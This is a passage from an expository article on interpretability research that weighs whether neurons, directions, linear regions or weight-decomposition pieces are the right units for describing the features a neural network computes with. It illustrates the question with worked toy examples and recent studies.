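One commenter argued that composites such as "red square" and "red circle" are harmless in practice, because someone who finds both has learned that the model represents red things and can add their effects to get the effect of red. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this defence would work equally well for neurons. Neurons describe a layer's activations exactly, and every linear feature is a combination of them, but the difficulty is knowing which combinations matter. The commenter answered that human concepts are still much easier to work with than raw neurons. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the network computes with those concepts.

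They also conceded that they had "not a knockdown argument" against studying activations. That seems right, because the argument rules out identifying features from activations alone, and much of the best evidence about neurons uses more than activations. Ablation measures what later layers do with a neuron, and the method that found small circuits of neurons for verb agreement ranked neurons using gradients from the output.

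### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues describe a more extreme separation in *Representation biases*, using the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. At each step, the computer holds an encrypted version of what the ordinary calculation would produce.

A miniature scheme shows how this is possible. Choose a secret odd number $p$ and encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, as

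$$c = m + 2r + pq$$

where $r$ is a small random number and $q$ is another random number. To decrypt $c$, divide by $p$ and check whether the remainder is odd. With $p = 101$, the numbers 512 and 710 both encrypt 1, because their remainders are 7 and 3, while 812 encrypts 0. Adding 512 and 710 gives 1,222, whose remainder is 10, so the sum encrypts 0, which is the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 363,520, has a remainder of 21, so it encrypts 1, which is their AND. Real schemes use enormous numbers and must stop the remainders growing too large, but XOR and AND are enough to build any logical calculation.

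Without the key, nobody could read the bits from these encrypted numbers with a linear probe. A system can therefore compute with variables that are neither neurons nor directions in its activations. This contradicts both forms of the premise in the concept sense. The contradiction is less clear in the computational sense, because later steps use each encrypted number as a unit.

This proves that such a case is possible, but it isn't evidence about trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. Their more practical worry is that interventions don't fully solve the problem of hidden features. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found by regression, clustering or principal components, so they don't test the features these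 methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause.

### Linear regions as the unit

If features are directions, scaling up an activation vector should make its features stronger without changing what they are. Black and colleagues scaled a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, and the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah". Neurons in later layers have thresholds, so a longer vector can switch some of them on or off. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that better units than directions are groups of neighbouring linear regions, within which the network applies nearly the same affine map.

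They tested three predictions. One was that small regions would have single meanings even where neurons don't. Most clusters of activations in an image classifier and in GPT-2 seemed to have one meaning, and so did clusters based only on which neurons were on. But most of the directions they found by factorising the activations also had one meaning, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions. Another was that more boundaries would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

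The third prediction mostly failed. Black and colleagues expected the classifier's answer to change where a scaled vector crossed many boundaries. Instead, the boundaries were densest when they shrank the vector to about half its length, and the answer often changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries. They also wrote that they were "not sure" whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

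The network for $x^2$ shows another difficulty with regions. Its neurons divide the number line into four regions, with slopes of −3, −1, 1 and 3. These describe the network's function exactly, but someone has to compare all four to see the square. The cougar experiment does count against the assumption, made in some versions of the weaker form, that a direction means the same thing at every scale, but replacing directions with regions seems too drastic a fix.

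### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised a related set of assumptions in 2024 under the name *strong feature hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that a network represents every variable it uses as a direction and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If so, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole network. Despite its name, the hypothesis builds on the weaker form of the premise, since it doesn't require the directions to be neurons.

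Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but disputes that they represent everything this way. A model might recognise Arabic because an "Arabic" direction becomes active, but this doesn't explain how the model computes the direction's value. If the explanation always requires another represented feature, it never ends, so at some point the network must do something without representing what it is doing. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling this unrepresented knowledge *tacit*. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule.

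Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, which chooses chess moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, its reasons may not be written down anywhere. But the search is ordinary program code outside the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example shows that a whole system can have tacit knowledge, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

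Another of Smith's examples is more likely to matter for ordinary layers. A program may keep a counter of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is a valid variable, but it corresponds to no property of the input, so looking at the examples that activate it strongly might never identify it. It would be a feature in the computational sense but not in the concept sense.

Smith still thinks SAEs can be useful for finding particular representations. The objection applies to attempts to prove a model safe by listing all its features and finding nothing dangerous. The same problem would arise even if every neuron had one clear meaning, because a complete list of what the neurons represent could still omit what the network does tacitly.

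### Features that need several dimensions

Some features may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for *irreducible* features, roughly those that don't separate into simpler ones along any choice of axes. It found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and the months arranged the same way.

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis, so that axis alone doesn't distinguish them. The second axis separates those two days, but it doesn't separate every pair equally well. Only the two axes together preserve the week's circular order. If the angle is the variable that later layers use, the weaker form of the premise is false for weekdays.

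It is unclear whether the models use the angle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as "two days after Monday". But Llama 3.1 8B does such sums with the ordinary addition mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found, and the result returns to a circular form only in late layers. Both findings could hold for a single model if the circle only stores the weekday and the addition mechanism reads it from there.

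Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays on the circle mean anything. They moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's predictions changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. Blocking predictions of weekday names weakened this pattern but didn't remove it. When they steered close to the output instead, the predictions changed more smoothly.

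The gaps between neighbouring days on the circle do not appear to represent time of day, which would place late Monday partway to Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large move off the circle shifted it by one or two hours. In web text, too, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

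Gupta and colleagues also found that each region of low sensitivity extends outwards from the centre like a spoke. This arguably makes weekdays fit the weaker form better, because seven states, each tied to a direction in a plane, resemble the pentagon of five overlapping features in the toy models more than they resemble one continuous variable. The circle is therefore weaker evidence against features being directions than it first seemed, although other multi-dimensional features may be continuous.

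### One layer read in two ways

Even if every feature is a direction, the features may not add up to the activations. Bushnaq imagines a model with 1,000 animal directions in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about particular animals, and others use the attributes, for example to work out whether somebody with allergies is at risk.

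A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let size be the first axis and furriness the second, and let "bear" be the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the input is a bear, the activation vector is

$$(0.8,\ 0.6) = 1 \times \text{bear} = 0.8 \times \text{size} + 0.6 \times \text{furriness}$$

One circuit reads the value 1 along "bear", while another reads 0.6 along "furriness". A dictionary that includes all three features with the values the circuits read would add up to (1.6, 1.2), twice the real vector. Halving the values fixes the sum but makes each value wrong. Including only animal features makes the allergy circuit appear to depend on a thousand separate inputs, and including only attribute features complicates the description of every fact about an animal.

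Several commenters objected that such a model has no real concept of a bear, since a bear is just its attributes. One added that the model couldn't tell a bear from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq agreed that the model can't represent an animal without attaching attributes to it, but disagreed that it would confuse the two. The model could add attributes to the usual vector for a rabbit, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits would still respond. Bushnaq also replied that a description using only attributes would make the circuits for animal facts very hard to recognise. This seems right if such circuits exist. Bushnaq suspects they are common but gives no measurements.

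The objection applies to one part of the weaker form, the equation that expresses activations as a sum of feature strengths times feature directions. It is compatible with the claim that each feature can be read along some direction. It is also compatible with one feature per neuron in a wide MLP layer, which could have separate neurons for bears and for furriness. The objection matters more for the residual stream, where many components read the same coordinates.

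### Using what happens downstream

The simplest reply to these arguments is to include the later weights in the analysis. In the network for $x^2$, the gradient of the output with respect to the four activations is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, which gives the readout direction directly. But larger networks have many outputs and further nonlinearities, and methods that look for sparse patterns in gradients have been hard to train. One researcher who had tried this in a related project called the optimisation "very brittle".

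Transcoders also use some of this information, as do SAEs trained on the model's final output. Chughtai and Bushnaq think such methods are an improvement but that the standard versions still fail in some of their cases. For example, if an MLP layer only rotates a curve that the network otherwise ignores, a transcoder will learn units for segments of the curve, because those units predict the rotated curve well.

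They also see this reply as a concession, because a researcher who needs the later weights to find the features has accepted that the activations alone don't identify them. That is true, but it is compatible with a weaker version of the premise, in which neurons carry the features and their outgoing weights help to show which features they carry.

### Decomposing the weights

A more radical reply is to start from the weights. *Parameter decomposition* writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

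$$W \approx u_1 v_1^{\top} + u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece of the matrix reads the incoming activations along $v$ and writes its result along $u$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training is meant to produce pieces such that the network needs only a few for any one input. The features are then derived from the pieces, as the directions they read and write.

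The first version of the method used a lot of memory because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less memory, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended to a toy transformer and parts of GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except its token embeddings.

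The method trains a separate network to predict how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. It removes the unnecessary pieces in many different combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the model's output. Removing all the unnecessary pieces together would be too weak a test, because a decomposition could pass it by having a separate piece for every training example, like a lookup table. When only some are removed, pieces meant for other examples would often remain and change the output.

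The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary for each token. Giving the method up to eight times as much capacity didn't increase the number of pieces it used, whereas transcoders kept splitting their units as they grew. This is better evidence of real structure than there is for most dictionaries. Language-model judges found the pieces about as coherent as ordinary transcoder units once the researchers ignored pieces with very low importance. In related work, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that tuning a single number in a 67-million-parameter model, the scale of one component, destroyed the model's ability to predict German.

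The decomposition is far from exact. When the model used only the necessary pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions, but a 320-step search produced one of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessary because such combinations are extremely rare, but they consider the current level of robustness too low.

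Applying the method's training objective to the network for $x^2$ suggests another limit. Treating the output weights (1, 1, 2, 2) as a single piece would correctly pick out the square, but the method also penalises pieces for being necessary too often. Splitting the weights into (1, 0, 2, 0), which matters only for positive inputs, and (0, 1, 0, 2), which matters only for negative ones, halves how often each piece is necessary and changes nothing else. Two half-squares therefore score better on the objective than one square. They describe the network reasonably well, but not obviously more truly than the single square does.

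Scaling up is a further problem. A summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter worried that the approach relies on each piece being unused for most tokens, but the most important circuits might be active much of the time. A reply conceded that the approach would have trouble separating circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

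Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make a different criticism, that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method ties each piece to a feature of the activations. On one matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a judge could pick out an unrelated example 62% of the time with their pieces, but only 20% of the time (chance) with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The comparison covers only one matrix in each of three models, and Cao and colleagues leave out the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination. Even so, their method relies on activations, although it was an attempt to scale up one meant to avoid relying on them.

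Parameter decomposition doesn't yet replace neurons either. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which pieces influence one another, but they haven't explained how the pieces combine at the nonlinearities, which in an MLP layer are at the neurons.

### Accepting several descriptions

The remaining reply is that a network may have no single correct set of features. Treating "red square" as one feature may be convenient for predicting what the model will write about red squares, while treating "red" and "square" as separate features may be convenient for tracing how a later layer works. Smith makes a similar point about calculators, whose answers anyone can predict from the rules of arithmetic without knowing how the circuits represent numbers.

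Some descriptions are still better than others. The angle no longer describes the adding network once an input leaves the circle, and listing the four neurons in the network for $x^2$ describes the layer completely but leaves out what it computes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by the changes researchers want to make to a model and the inputs they care about. By that standard, neurons can be the right unit for some purposes but not others, and anyone who accepts this has to give up the claim that a layer's activations are *the* features it has learned.
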